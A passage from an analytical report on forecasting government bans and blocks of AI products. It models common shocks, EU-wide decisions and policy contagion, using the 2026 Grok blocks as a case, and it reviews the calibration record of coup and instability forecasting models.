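| Public harm from one popular product | Nationwide block | Any country where people use it | Grok, January 2026: three governments |
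| A dangerous ability in a new model | Ban or halt | Mainly those that host the developer or its computers | Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026: one government |
| Fear of foreign access to data | Nationwide block | Rivals of the developer's home country, or strict privacy regulators | DeepSeek, January 2025: one government |
| A conflict over strategic supplies | Seizure | The few that host an important developer | Nexperia, a chipmaker, in 2025: one government |

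In three of the four precedents, only one government took drastic action. Many governments received the same news, but most lacked the power or the motive to act. A model with one shared factor for all 190 countries and all kinds of action would therefore be too crude. Scandals over a product might raise the chance of a block in dozens of countries at once, while hardly changing the chance that any government seizes a developer.

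A common Poisson shock model handles this better. Lindskog and McNeil, in *Common Poisson Shock Models*, describe a general version for insurance and credit losses. Longstaff (2011), in *Systemic Sovereign Credit Risk*, applies the idea to government debt. A government defaults either for reasons of its own or in the wake of a shock that could affect all countries, and each country has its own probability of defaulting after a shock. For AI, the formula would be

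at-least-one probability = 1 − e^(−(s + μq))

where s is the expected number of actions per year that have purely national causes, μ is the expected number of shocks per year, and q is the chance that at least one government acts after a shock.

Suppose national causes give each of 190 countries a 0.2% chance of blocking a chatbot in a year, so that s is 0.38. Suppose also that shocks come once every ten years on average, and that each country then has a 3% chance of responding with a block. At least one country would respond to almost every shock (q is 99.7%), and the chance of at least one block in a year is 38%. If each country's chance of responding doubled to 6%, the expected number of blocks would rise from 0.95 to about 1.5 a year, but the chance of at least one block would stay at 38%. Doubling the frequency of shocks instead would raise that chance to 44%. When shocks are large enough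 that at least one government will almost certainly respond, a forecaster should spend time estimating how often they happen rather than how many governments would join in.

Those frequencies can't be estimated from the precedents, because the table includes only cases in which a government acted. Three of the UN's 193 members blocked Grok, a response rate of about 1.6%. Counting only Grok would make governments look more responsive than they are, since other AI scandals may have led to no bans. A fair estimate requires a list of serious AI incidents compiled without regard to how governments responded.

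### When the EU acts as one

Dependence between countries is strongest when a single decision covers them all. If the European Commission restricted a general-purpose model throughout the EU, people in 27 countries would lose access because of one decision. A forecaster who includes that risk separately for each member state counts it 27 times.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that the Commission bans a chatbot across the EU during 2027, and each member state independently has a 0.5% chance of banning one by itself. Adding the two and treating the 27 countries as independent at 2.5% each gives a 50% chance of at least one ban in the EU that year. The correct calculation has 28 decision-makers, one at 2% and 27 at 0.5%:

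1 − 0.98 × 0.995²⁷ ≈ 14%

If the question covers only the national governments of UN members, the forecaster should drop the Commission's 2% and use the 27 national probabilities, which together give about 13%.

Sharing a law correlates governments' actions less than sharing a decision does. Every EU country has the privacy regulation that Italy used against ChatGPT in March 2023, but each national authority decides for itself whether to use it. The formula should therefore treat these authorities as separate decision-makers affected by a common factor, such as a new court ruling on how the regulation applies to AI. They might also hold back if they expect the European Commission to act, which would make national and EU-wide bans partial substitutes.

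Political ties are also an unreliable guide to how much risk governments share. In *Systemic sovereign credit risk*, Ang and Longstaff (2013) compared the US Treasury and individual US states with major eurozone countries. They found much less shared default risk among the American borrowers than among the eurozone countries, even though the states belong to a single country. In both groups, they linked the shared risk to financial market conditions. Similarly, two countries whose people use the same chatbot might share more risk of a block than two countries in the same political union whose people use different ones.

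## Does one government's action make others more likely to act?

Governments sometimes copy each other's AI bans, but copying mostly affects how many governments act rather than whether any does. Contagion, where one government's action itself makes others more likely to act, is hard to tell apart from a common shock, where governments react separately to the same event. The best AI example is the week in January 2026 when Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines all blocked Grok.

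### The Grok blocks

By late December 2025, many users of Elon Musk's social network X were asking Grok to undress people in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that Grok made more than three million sexualised images in under two weeks (Jahangir, 2026, *Regulators Are Going After Grok and X*). More than 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

Indonesia was the first country to block Grok, on 10 January, and Malaysia followed the next day. An Indonesian official said that Grok had no effective safeguards to stop people making pornography from photos of real Indonesian residents (Ng and Tarigan, 2026, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds*). The Philippines announced its block on 15 January and ordered it on 16 January.

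| Country | First known formal step | Block | Lifted | Main stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia | 7 January | 10 January | 1 February, on conditions | Sexual images of real people without their consent |
| Malaysia | 3 January | 11 January | 23 January | X relied on users to report abuse |
| Philippines | 16 January | 16 January | 21 January | Precaution, to protect women and minors |

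All three governments lifted their blocks after X or xAI added safeguards or promised to. Indonesia kept its block longest and wanted a written commitment to obey its laws, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access* (2026). The Philippine block lasted only about five days, so it would not count for a question that required a block to last a week.

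Many more governments took weaker steps. Cyprus Mail's *Grok faces global scrutiny for sexualised AI deepfakes* (2026) lists investigations by Britain, Ireland, Canada, Australia and the European Commission, among others. India gave X 72 hours to report on what it was doing, and Brazil gave xAI 30 days to stop the images. Italy's data protection authority, which had issued three AI bans since 2023, only published a warning.

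Some of these governments could have gone further. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, can ask a court to block a site, but the court may agree only if blocking is an appropriate and proportionate way to prevent significant harm. Canada's AI minister ruled out banning X, and a French envoy would not say whether France would follow Indonesia and Malaysia, according to Indonesia Tribune's *It's a Scam* (2026).

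### Copying, or one scandal?

Malaysia's regulator had opened its case a week before Indonesia blocked Grok, so the closeness of the two countries' blocks does not show that Malaysia copied Indonesia. The regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026). X replied on 7 and 9 January. Bernama's *Temporary Ban On Grok Effective Today* (2026) reported that the regulator found the replies dealt mainly with how users could report images and ignored the risks in Grok's design. The regulator did not mention Indonesia among its reasons.

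Malaysia's regulator blocked Grok two days after an unsatisfactory second reply, so the block looks like the next step in the regulator's own process. Indonesia's example may have brought the block forward by a few days or made it easier to defend, but Malaysia would probably have blocked Grok that month anyway.

The evidence of copying is much stronger in the Philippines. The government had no recorded local cases of abuse when it acted, and a senior cybercrime official pointed to the bans in other countries, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT orders blocking of Grok AI over public safety risks* (2026). The government went ahead even though X had, hours earlier, announced new limits on undressing people in images. The telecommunications secretary said X's pledge would make no difference, according to Khaleej Times' *Philippines plans to ban Grok 'by tonight' over deepfakes* (2026).

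False reports of foreign bans may have influenced Philippine officials. *DICT blocks AI Chatbot 'Grok' over sexually explicit deepfakes* (2026), an article from the country's state news agency carried by SunStar, listed Britain, France and the EU among the places that had banned Grok. All three had only started investigations or other legal steps. A government can therefore follow a ban that was reported but never imposed, and anyone coding data from the same article would record several false bans.

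Similarities between the three countries also explain part of the cluster. Trajano (2026) argues in *Grok* that all three already had the legal powers and practical experience to block websites, because they had blocked sites over pornography, gambling and illegal sales. Trajano doubts that religious conservatism was the reason, since other conservative societies saw the same images and did not block Grok.

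The scandal was therefore probably the main cause, though the Philippines probably did some copying too. In the coding sheet's field for copying, the Malaysian act should get "no direct evidence" and the Philippine act "probable".

### How policies spread

Political scientists call the spread of policies between governments diffusion. In 2008, Charles Shipan and Craig Volden studied antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000 and found evidence of four mechanisms.

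- **Learning:** a government watches what happens after another one acts. After January 2026, any regulator could see that a short block had been followed by concessions from xAI.
- **Competition:** a government responds to what it might gain or lose economically. It could copy a neighbour's ban so that the banned service doesn't move in, or refuse to copy it in order to attract AI companies.
- **Imitation:** a government copies another because of who it is, whether or not the policy worked. In Shipan and Volden's study, cities imitated larger ones.
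- **Coercion:** a more powerful government applies pressure. This can also stop a policy from spreading. When Britain's prime minister refused to rule out banning X, a member of the US Congress called for sanctions on Britain if it did.

Shipan and Volden found that the effect of imitation faded sooner than that of the other three ways policies spread. If AI bans spread mostly by imitation, a ban from last spring should have little effect on next year's forecast. If governments learn from each other, the effect could last for years, because the lesson that a block produces concessions would still apply.

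### Earlier adopters as a predictor

The standard test for diffusion goes back to a 1990 study of American state lotteries by Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry. Their data had one row per state and year, as in a hazard model for AI bans. The predictors included the state's finances, whether an election was near, and how many neighbouring states already had a lottery. States were more likely to adopt a lottery when more of their neighbours had one, even after the model accounted for the other predictors.

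For AI bans, the forecaster would add one more term to each country's score:

coefficient × number of neighbours that blocked a chatbot last month

Arvenia, the invented country, has a score of −5.7 and a 0.33% chance of blocking a chatbot in January 2027. If the coefficient were 2 and one neighbour had blocked a chatbot in December, Arvenia's score would rise to −3.7 and its chance to 2.4%. Researchers may define "neighbours" as countries that share a border, or as trading partners, allies, or countries with the same language or legal tradition.

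The model's results depend heavily on the length of the period. All three Grok blocks fall in January 2026, so in monthly data none of the three countries had a neighbour that had acted the month before, and the model would show no copying, even by the Philippines. In daily data, Indonesia's block comes one day before Malaysia's, so the model would count Malaysia's block as a response to Indonesia's, although Malaysia had been preparing it for a week.

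#### How a shared shock passes for contagion

Suppose two countries never influence each other. A scandal over a chatbot breaks out in 2% of months. Each country has a 20% chance of blocking the chatbot in a month with a scandal and a 0.1% chance in any other month, which averages to about 0.5% per month. But in months when the first country blocks the chatbot, the second has a 16% chance of doing so, about 32 times its average, because most blocks happen during scandals.

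A researcher who left scandals out of the model would conclude that the countries were copying each other. Adding a measure of scandals would correct this error only if it captured how alarming each one was. A count of AI incidents would give the same weight to Grok's three million images as to a minor privacy complaint, so governments' shared reaction to the images would still look like copying.

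Countries can also seem to influence each other because they are similar. If Southeast Asian governments have both the power and the habit of blocking websites, their bans will cluster on a map even if none of them influences another. In a 2008 theoretical paper, Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter compared governments that learn from each other with governments that learn only from their own experience. They found that much of the accepted evidence for diffusion could have come from the second group.

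Officials' actions before the first ban are often better evidence than a regression of whether governments copied each other or responded to a common shock. An investigation already under way suggests a common shock, while an official citing foreign bans when there is no local harm suggests copying.

### Coups, lockdowns and grounded aircraft

*Are Coups Really Contagious?*, a 2018 paper by Michael Miller, Michael Joseph and Dorothy Ohl, found no convincing evidence that coups spread from one country to another. Coups had for decades seemed clearly contagious because they came in waves, especially in Africa and Latin America. Earlier studies had disagreed, partly because each made its own choices about which countries count as neighbours, how long the influence lasts, and which other factors to include. Miller, Joseph and Ohl ran more than a million models with different combinations of these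 choices and looked at the whole spread of results, a method called extreme bounds analysis. Using the same method, they found that protests, civil wars and moves to democracy do spread.

Revolts may spread between countries more readily than coups because ordinary people can be inspired by a revolt next door, whereas a coup depends on what a few officers can get away with at home. It is hard to say which of the two an AI ban resembles more. A few officials decide on it, as in a coup, but they do so openly and often under public pressure, and they can cite a foreign ban to justify their own.

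This result doesn't necessarily contradict the forecasting model of Beger and colleagues, which gave most of its weight to contagion from neighbouring countries. That model covered popular revolts as well as coups, and its weights came from the years of the Arab Spring. A predictor also doesn't have to be a cause. Trouble in a neighbouring country can be a useful warning even when both countries are reacting to the same rise in food prices.

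The evidence for copying is stronger for COVID-19 restrictions. In a 2020 study, Abiel Sebhatu and colleagues examined when the rich countries of the OECD adopted measures such as closing schools and limiting gatherings early in the pandemic. Infection numbers varied widely between countries, yet most acted within a few weeks of each other. The researchers found that what other countries had already done strongly influenced each government's decision. Strong democracies were slower to act but more likely to follow countries nearby. The researchers warned that, by following others, some countries may have locked down too early or too late.

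Here too, common shocks are difficult to rule out. A government that closed its schools in mid-March 2020 had seen both Italy's lockdown and its overcrowded hospitals, so it may have been copying Italy's policy or responding to what it had learned about the disease. Controlling for each country's current infections cannot fully separate these explanations, because governments feared the infections they expected to have in two weeks.

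The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX is a closer match for an emergency halt, because regulators stopped a product over a suspected safety defect. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and regulators let the rest keep flying. A second crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 157. China grounded the aircraft the next day, and Indonesia did so soon after. Britain, Australia, India and the EU's aviation agency, among others, did the same on 12 March.

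The United States, where Boeing is based, at first declined to ground the aircraft. On 12 March its regulator said that it had found no basis for doing so and that no foreign authority had supplied data to justify it. It grounded them on 13 March, the same day as Canada, and both cited new satellite data on the flight path. The new evidence partly explains the American reversal, but by then American officials were also nearly alone in letting the aircraft fly. If a third one had crashed, they would have had to explain why they hadn't grounded it when almost everyone else had.

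Regulators might face the same pressure after a serious AI accident. They faced much less of it over Grok, because any government that left the chatbot running was one of many that did.

The aircraft case also shows how little later actions matter to a forecast of whether at least one government will act. A question on whether any government would ground the 737 MAX in March 2019 would have resolved "yes" when China did so on 11 March, even if none of the dozens of governments that followed had acted.

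### A model in which events trigger events

The Hawkes process is a standard model for events that make further events more likely. Seismologists use it for earthquakes and their aftershocks. Browning, Patten and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian spatiotemporal modelling of political violence and conflict events*, fitted a version to weekly counts of protests, riots, battles and other events in Bangladesh, Nepal, Pakistan and Sri Lanka from 2010 to 2014. Leaving out the geographical part, the expected number of events in week t is

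λₜ = μ + α × [sum over all earlier weeks s of yₛ × g(t − s)]

Here μ is the baseline, the number of events expected each week without any triggering, and yₛ is the number of events in week s. The function g spreads an event's influence over the weeks that follow, and its values add up to 1. The most important number is α, the average number of further events that each event directly triggers.

If α is 0.6, one government's ban leads directly to 0.6 copies on average, those lead to 0.36 more, and so on:

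1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + 0.216 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 2.5

An average episode therefore has 2.5 bans, one original and 1.5 copies. Copies make up 60% of all bans, which is the same number as α. If the number of copies of each ban follows a Poisson distribution, 55% of episodes consist of a single ban and 13% have five or more.

If α were above 1, each event would trigger more than one other on average, and the number of events would grow without limit. AI bans can't grow without limit because there are only 193 UN members, and each has little reason to ban the same chatbot twice. The model works best when episodes involve a small share of all governments.

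The Hawkes process doesn't solve the problem of telling contagion from common shocks. If the baseline rate is constant, the model attributes most of the bans in a burst after a scandal to earlier bans, even if the scandal prompted them. Fitted to daily data on AI bans, it would attribute Malaysia's block largely to Indonesia's.

### Counting only the first movers

In a Hawkes process with no recent events, the rate stays at μ until the first event, because there is nothing yet to trigger another. The chance of at least one event in a year is therefore

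1 − e^(−μ)

where μ is now the yearly first-mover rate, meaning the rate at which new episodes begin. α does not appear in the formula. It affects only what happens after the first act, when an at-least-one question has already resolved.

A forecaster who treats every action as independent will therefore overestimate the probability of at least one. Suppose governments have taken an average of two drastic actions on AI a year, and 60% of them were copies of another government's action. Treating them all as independent gives a probability of 1 − e^(−2), or 86%, for at least one in the coming year. Counting only the 0.8 a year that were not copies gives 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55%.

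The table shows how this depends on the share of copies. Every row has the same average of two acts a year.

| Share of acts that are copies | Average acts per episode | New episodes per year | Chance of at least one act in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 2 | 86% |
| 30% | 1.4 | 1.4 | 75% |
| 60% | 2.5 | 0.8 | 55% |
| 90% | 10 | 0.2 | 18% |

Copying has been less common among real bans than the 60% in the example. Of the seven known bans, only Malaysia's and the Philippines' blocks on Grok are likely candidates, so at most about 29% were copies, or 14% if only the Philippines copied. These shares would change quickly if a future scandal led ten governments to act in one week.

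The same correction applies to a model built from national probabilities. Suppose each of 190 countries has a 0.5% chance of blocking a chatbot in a year, 0.2 percentage points from its own initiative and the rest from copying other countries. A forecast for Norway should use 0.5%, since a copied block cuts off Norwegians just as an original one would. A forecast of at least one block anywhere should use 0.2%, since a copied block requires an earlier one, and this gives 32% instead of 61%. If the model uses neighbours' recent bans as a predictor, the forecaster can make this correction by setting that predictor to zero rather than to its historical average.

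#### Does it matter whether the others were copying?

Whether governments copy one another hardly matters for counting past episodes. The Grok blocks count as one episode whether Malaysia and the Philippines copied Indonesia or all three reacted to the same images. But copying does matter for predicting what happens after the next scandal.

Suppose a chatbot causes a scandal and three governments might block it. If each decides independently and has a 50% chance of blocking it, there is an 88% chance that at least one does. If instead one government has a 50% chance of blocking it and the other two copy its decision, the chance of at least one block is 50%. The expected number of blocks is 1.5 in both cases.

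Malaysia was already investigating Grok when Indonesia banned it in January 2026, which made at least one ban more likely than if Indonesia had been the only government considering one. If Indonesia's minister had hesitated, Malaysia would probably have issued the first ban a day later. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk’s Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) identifies no single government as decisive and reports experts' view that action against Grok was likely inevitable. A scandal that several regulators are already investigating separately is therefore more likely to lead to at least one ban than a scandal that only one is investigating.

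### When earlier acts do change the forecast

Copying can raise the at-least-one probability if a government acted shortly before the forecast period began. The first act within the period could then be a copy of the earlier one. The formula becomes

at-least-one probability = 1 − e^(−(μ + r))

where r is the number of direct copies still expected during the period from acts that came before it.

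Suppose a government bans a chatbot on 1 December, α is 0.6, and copies arrive after three months on average, with the chance of a new one fading steadily. About 70% of the ban's influence would fall in the following calendar year, so r is about 0.42 (0.6 × 0.7). With a first-mover rate of 0.8, this raises the probability of at least one act that year from 55% to 71%. If copies arrived after a week on average, almost all would come by the end of December, and the probability would stay at 55%.

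The Grok blocks point to the shorter delay, as the Philippines acted six days after Indonesia and no other government is known to have followed. One reason may be that xAI's concessions removed much of the motive for further blocks. On 14 January, according to Cyprus Mail, it restricted image editing and began blocking images of people in revealing clothing in places where they are illegal.

Milder acts can also lead to drastic ones. A warning or an investigation can alert other regulators, give them evidence, or make a ban look like the natural next step. India sent X a notice on 2 January, before any government had blocked Grok. BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk’s Grok AI* (2026) reported that the Philippine ministry said it was monitoring action against Grok worldwide. Most of that action consisted of investigations.

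A forecaster can account for this by adding a separate term for milder acts. If governments take ten milder acts a year, and each leads to an average of 0.02 additional bans, together they add 0.2 to the yearly rate. With 0.8 new episodes a year from other causes, the chance of at least one ban rises from 55% to 63%. But if the 0.8 comes from the historical record, it already includes bans that milder acts prompted. Adding the full 0.2 would count those bans twice, so only an increase in milder acts should raise the forecast.

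One government's action could plausibly make others more likely to act, because legal action can continue long after a ban ends. Two American attorneys general sued several of Musk's companies over Grok's images in November 2026, almost ten months after Indonesia lifted the last of the three blocks on Grok, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity* (2026). But if most of these cases lead to fines or settlements, they could make bans less likely by giving governments another way to respond.

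Copying also matters when the question covers only some governments, because the first mover may be outside the set. If the question is whether any EU member will ban a chatbot in 2027, a ban in Britain or the United States would not count, but it could prompt one in the EU that would. The forecaster should then add the expected number of copies of outside bans to the set's own first-mover rate. This adjustment matters little when the set is all 193 UN members, because it already includes almost every government that others would copy.

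## How well calibrated have political forecasting models been?

Political forecasting models have ranked countries by risk fairly well, but their probabilities have often been too high or too low overall. One well-documented model predicted more than twice as many coup attempts in 2017 as there probably were, and a model calibrated to the quiet years that followed would have predicted far too few in the early 2020s. The probability that at least one government will take drastic action on AI depends on the overall level of the country probabilities, so a forecast using these methods would have the same weakness.

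### Two forecasts of at least one coup

Few published forecasts give the chance that an event will happen at least once anywhere in the world. Two come from CoupCast, a project that used machine learning to estimate each country's monthly risk of a coup. The Conversation (2018) reported that CoupCast had put the chance of at least one coup in the world at 88% for 2018, down from 99% a year in the late 20th century. No coup happened that year. For 2019, CoupCast gave an 81% chance of at least one coup attempt, and soldiers in Gabon attempted a coup on 7 January.

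The 88% is for a "coup" and the 81% for a "coup attempt", but both figures are probably for attempts. The difference matters because about half of all attempts fail (233 of the 463 since 1950 succeeded, according to the article). The article calls 2007 the only other year in the past century without a coup, but the only attempt in 2016, in Turkey, also failed, according to Predictive Heuristics, the blog of two coup forecasters. The statement about 2007 therefore makes sense only if "coup" includes failed attempts.

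Whether the 88% forecast missed depends on whose count is used. The standard list comes from the political scientists Powell and Thyne, who define a coup attempt as an illegal and overt move by the military or other state elites to unseat the sitting executive. They count an attempt as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. VOA's *By The Numbers* (2023), which draws on their data, lists no African leader ousted in 2018, and The Conversation found no coups anywhere that year. But *The countries to watch for a coup* (2019), by the risk consultancy Maplecroft, counts one attempt in 2018 without identifying it.

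CoupCast's score depends heavily on that one disputed event. If 2018 had no attempt, the average Brier score of the two forecasts is 0.41, worse than the 0.25 from always forecasting 50%, but if it had one attempt, the average is 0.025, which is close to perfect. The official record can also change later. In August 2026, Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger and warned that coming updates would substantially revise their data.

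The Gabon attempt made the worldwide forecast for 2019 correct, but CoupCast had ranked Gabon 47th in sub-Saharan Africa for coup risk, above only Tanzania and Seychelles (The Conversation, 2019). President Ali Bongo had fallen ill the previous October and stayed abroad, and the African Union and the United Nations had publicly urged restraint. Someone following the news could have noticed the danger, but the model relied on economic and political indicators that made Gabon look stable.

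### Five attempts expected in 2017

The forecasts for 2017 are a better test of whether the probabilities were too high or too low overall, because they came with an expected total. In *Where are coups most likely to occur in 2017?*, Ward and Beger (2017) gave each of 161 countries a probability of at least one coup attempt that year. Burundi's was the highest, at 12%. The probabilities added up to about five expected attempts, of which three would succeed and two would fail.

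Only one coup succeeded in 2017, in Zimbabwe. Counts of failed attempts differ, but Maplecroft called 2018 the first year since 2011 with just one attempt, which implies that 2017 had at least two. If attempts are independent and the expected number was five, the chance of one or none is 4%, and the chance of two or fewer is 12%. The shortfall could be due to chance, but it is more likely that the forecast was too high.

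Ward and Beger warned when they published that their numbers were "probably on the high side", because the models were trained mostly on decades with five to ten attempts a year, and there had been only two to four a year since 2001. They published the models' figures unadjusted and put the warning in the text, so readers who used only the table would not have known to correct the probabilities.

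Asking only whether there would be at least one attempt would have hidden the problem. An expected total of five implies a 99% chance of at least one attempt, and there was at least one. A rival model that expected two would have given 86%, and so would have scored slightly worse on that question. But if there was exactly one attempt, that count was eight times as likely under the rival model (27%) as under the original (3.4%).

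This kind of error matters more when events are rarer. If the true expected number of coups is four a year, a forecaster who is off by up to a factor of two in either direction will still put the probability of at least one coup at 86% or more. If the expected number is one a year, which is closer to the rate of new episodes of AI bans, the forecaster's estimate could be anywhere from 39% to 86%.

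### The coups of 2020 to 2023

The forecasts then erred in the opposite direction, as coups became more common. No year from 2015 to 2020 had more than two successful coups, but 2021 had five, the most since 1999, according to Axios' *Coups are making a comeback* (2022). VOA counts 17 coup attempts in Africa from 2010 to 2019 and 14 from the start of 2020 to early October 2023, so the yearly rate more than doubled, from 1.7 to 3.7.

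In January 2019, The Conversation's article on Gabon said that coups should continue to decline. CoupCast had already lowered its probability of at least one attempt in Africa from 69% for 2018 to 55.5% for 2019, although the continent had averaged about two attempts a year since 2000. If attempts are independent, that average implies an 86% chance of at least one attempt in a year, while 55.5% corresponds to about 0.8 expected attempts. At 0.8 a year, Africa would have had about three attempts from January 2020 to early October 2023, but it had more than four times as many.

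The worldwide figure would have failed in the same way. An 81% chance of at least one coup attempt corresponds to about 1.7 expected attempts. At that rate, the chance of five or more attempts in 2021 would have been about 3%, but there were five successful coups that year, not counting failed attempts.

CoupCast did better at identifying individual countries. *Predicting Regime Change*, citing The Washington Post, says that CoupCast predicted upheavals in Chad and Mali in 2021. IGCC, a research institute at the University of California, noted that CoupCast also showed a significant risk for Mali in May 2022, the month the Malian government said it had foiled a coup. But both examples were chosen after the events, and Mali was an obvious candidate by 2022 because it had already had coups in August 2020 and May 2021.

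No continuous CoupCast record covers the whole wave. The original estimates stop in August 2021, and the project moved to the University of Central Florida that December, according to CoupCast's page. The nonprofit One Earth Future had run CoupCast since 2016, but its director had come to doubt that the predictions could affect policy much. Long records of live forecasts are rare partly because projects like this depend on a few people and one funder.

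### What one outcome a year can show

Suppose someone had forecast an 85% chance of at least one coup attempt in the world for each year from 2018 to 2023. By The Conversation's count, there were none in 2018 and at least one in each of the other five years. The forecasts would look very well calibrated, since 83% of the years had an attempt, but the expected number of attempts underlying the 85% would have been much too low for 2021.

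Even ten years of outcomes provide little evidence of how well calibrated a model is. The table compares an 88% true chance of at least one coup each year with a 70% chance, assuming the years are independent.

| Years with at least one coup, out of ten | Probability if the true chance is 88% | Probability if the true chance is 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Ten | 28% | 3% |
| Nine | 38% | 12% |
| Eight | 23% | 23% |
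| Seven or fewer | 11% | 62% |

A forecaster who said 88% every year and was right about the chance would still see the event in seven or fewer years out of ten about 11% of the time. Seeing it in eight years wouldn't help distinguish a true chance of 88% from one of 70%, because that result is equally likely under both. It would take about thirty years to have a good chance of telling them apart. The true chance would also have to stay the same throughout, and the number of coups has not stayed steady for even fifteen years.

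Issuing forecasts more often helps less than it seems to, because the forecast periods overlap. *Lessons from near real-time forecasting of irregular leadership changes* (Ward and Beger, 2017) describes issuing a new six-month forecast every month during 2015. Those twelve forecasts together cover only 17 months, less than three separate half-years, and a single coup can count as a success in up to six of them.

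### How good are the country-level records?

Country-level forecasts provide many more outcomes to check, and the models look better on them, at least when judged by discrimination. When Predictive Heuristics tested the method behind its 2020 coup forecasts on the years 2010 to 2019, the area under the ROC curve was 0.81, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

The model looks less impressive when judged by precision, the share of flagged countries that really had an attempt. Averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs, its precision was 0.047, so only about one flag in twenty was right. That is about four times the 0.012 expected from flagging countries at random, since 1.2% of the country-years in the test had an attempt. The test included only 18 country-years with an attempt.

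The best-known model in the field, which Goldstone and colleagues built for the US government's Political Instability Task Force, distinguished countries heading for instability from stable ones two years ahead with more than 80% accuracy. But instability began in just under 2% of the country-years in their data. If the model correctly classified 80% of unstable cases and 80% of stable ones, only about 7% of its warnings would be followed by instability.

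Its accuracy also didn't last. In *The Future is a Moving Target*, Bowlsby, Chenoweth and colleagues (2019) retested the model on different periods and found that its predictive power varied a great deal. It did best from 1995 to 2004, the same period Goldstone and colleagues had used to validate it, and relatively poorly in later years. They found that the Arab Spring, which brought revolts to autocracies that had seemed stable, did not fully explain the decline. Models of nonviolent uprisings and of armed conflict had similar problems. They conclude that the causes of instability change over time.

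A model may also look best in the period used to validate it because researchers tried several versions and kept the one that did best on those years. This partly fits the model to those years, even if the researchers never used them to estimate its coefficients. Predictive Heuristics lists this among the risks in its own coup forecasts, along with predictors that accidentally contain information from the future. There is no evidence that either problem affected Goldstone and colleagues' model, but both are good reasons to give more weight to forecasts made before the event.

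### The six-month forecasts and Yemen

Ward and Beger's six-month forecasts of irregular leadership changes come closer to that standard, though not all of them meet it. Those for January to June 2015 used data only up to December 2014, but the team finished them late, when Yemen already seemed to have had such a change. Yemen's president resigned in January, withdrew his resignation in February and fled to Saudi Arabia in March. The model's highest probabilities were 5.8% for Burkina Faso, 5.5% for Egypt and 4.4% for Ukraine. Yemen ranked 33rd and was not in the published list.

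*When forecasting goes wrong (maybe)* (Predictive Heuristics, 2015) examines what went wrong in forecasts by Beger's team, which had ranked Yemen third for mid-2014. The team then added data from the 1990s, dropped some predictors that were unavailable for that decade, and corrected a variable for the share of Yemen's population excluded from political power. The old data showed that share jumping to about 20% after 2010 because of the method used to fill in missing values, while the corrected data showed it at zero. Yemen ranked high again only when the team undid all three changes, so its earlier rank had depended partly on what was probably an error.

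Protests and fighting in August 2014 pushed Yemen up to ninth in the model's September forecasts. Houthi rebels took the capital that month. Yemen then fell in the ranking, although the crisis was getting worse. Predictive Heuristics concluded that the case did not call for major changes to the model. That seems reasonable, since rebuilding a model after each miss would fit it ever more closely to a few past cases.

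The forecast probabilities changed even more than Yemen's rank. If leadership changes in different countries are independent, the five highest probabilities for April to September 2014 imply a 54% chance of a change in at least one of the five countries. The five highest for January to June 2015 imply a 21% chance. The world may have been calmer at the start of 2015, since Ukraine alone had 28% in the earlier forecast, but the team had also changed its data and models between the two forecasts.

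The 2015 list allows a rough check on calibration. The probabilities for its seven countries added up to 0.3, and the team expected a list of that kind to contain half of all leadership changes. If both figures were right, the forecasts implied about 0.6 changes worldwide in those six months and a 45% chance of at least one. The average from 2001 to 2014 was 1.7 changes per half-year, which implies an 82% chance of at least one. The model's probabilities would have been almost three times too low, unless there was good reason to expect an unusually quiet half-year.

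### Should forecasters trust rankings more than probabilities?

Modellers often advise readers to pay attention to the ranking of countries instead of the probabilities. Beger did so when a reader questioned the 9% that his team had given Thailand before the coup of May 2014. He explained that the team focused on the ranking because probabilities for such rare events are always low.

The reader, who signed as Russ, was not convinced. He wrote that anyone who reads *The Economist* could name 20 unstable countries, and that some of them would have coups. A forecaster who gives probabilities, by contrast, can be proved wrong. He also suggested judging the model by what happened in all 20 countries by the end of the period, rather than by one success.

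He had the better argument, at least for anyone who needs more than a watch list. Rankings can also be as fragile as probabilities. Yemen's rank moved by thirty places when researchers changed how they filled in missing data.

The modellers also rely on the level of the probabilities. Ward and Beger told readers of the 2017 forecasts to expect, on average, one attempt among ten countries with a 10% risk each, which is true only if the probabilities are calibrated.

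### Correcting the level

#### Recalibration

The simplest repair is to compare a model's past probabilities with what happened and adjust them to match. VIEWS, a conflict forecasting system run by researchers in Uppsala and Oslo, built this step into its early versions. The researchers estimated their models on older data, made predictions for a later period that they had held back, and fitted a correction of the form

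corrected log-odds = a + b × original log-odds

where the log-odds are the logarithm of the chance of an event divided by the chance of none. The number a moves all the probabilities up or down, and b spreads them out or squeezes them together. If b is positive, the ranking of countries does not change.

The 2017 coup forecasts averaged about 3.1% per country, while 1.2% of the country-years tested for 2010 to 2019 had a coup attempt. Leaving b at 1 and choosing a to bring the average down to roughly 1.2% would lower Burundi's forecast from 12% to about 5% and Turkey's from 10% to about 4%. The expected number of attempts would fall from five to about two, and the chance of at least one from 99% to about 85%.

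That correction would have suited 2017 much better. But a forecaster who still used it in 2021 would have put the chance of five or more attempts at only about 4%. Recalibration adjusts a model to fit the recent past, so it fails when the rate changes. It also needs events to compare the forecasts with. For AI there are only seven known bans, and a forecaster would already have used all of them to estimate the model.

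#### Rolling re-estimation

Forecasters can also refit the model every year. According to *Predicting Regime Change*, CoupCast's developers trained their regression models on data from 1950 to 1974 to predict 1975, then added that year's predictions and retrained to predict 1976, and so on to the present. This imitates live forecasting, but the growing dataset still gives a lot of weight to decades when coups were common. Forecasters could instead train only on recent years.

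VOA's counts for Africa allow a comparison of the two approaches in their simplest form, without predictors. The last two columns show forecasts of each period's yearly rate, the first based on the previous decade and the second on all earlier years since 1950.

| Period | Actual attempts per year | Forecast from the previous decade | Forecast from all earlier years |
|---|---|---|---|
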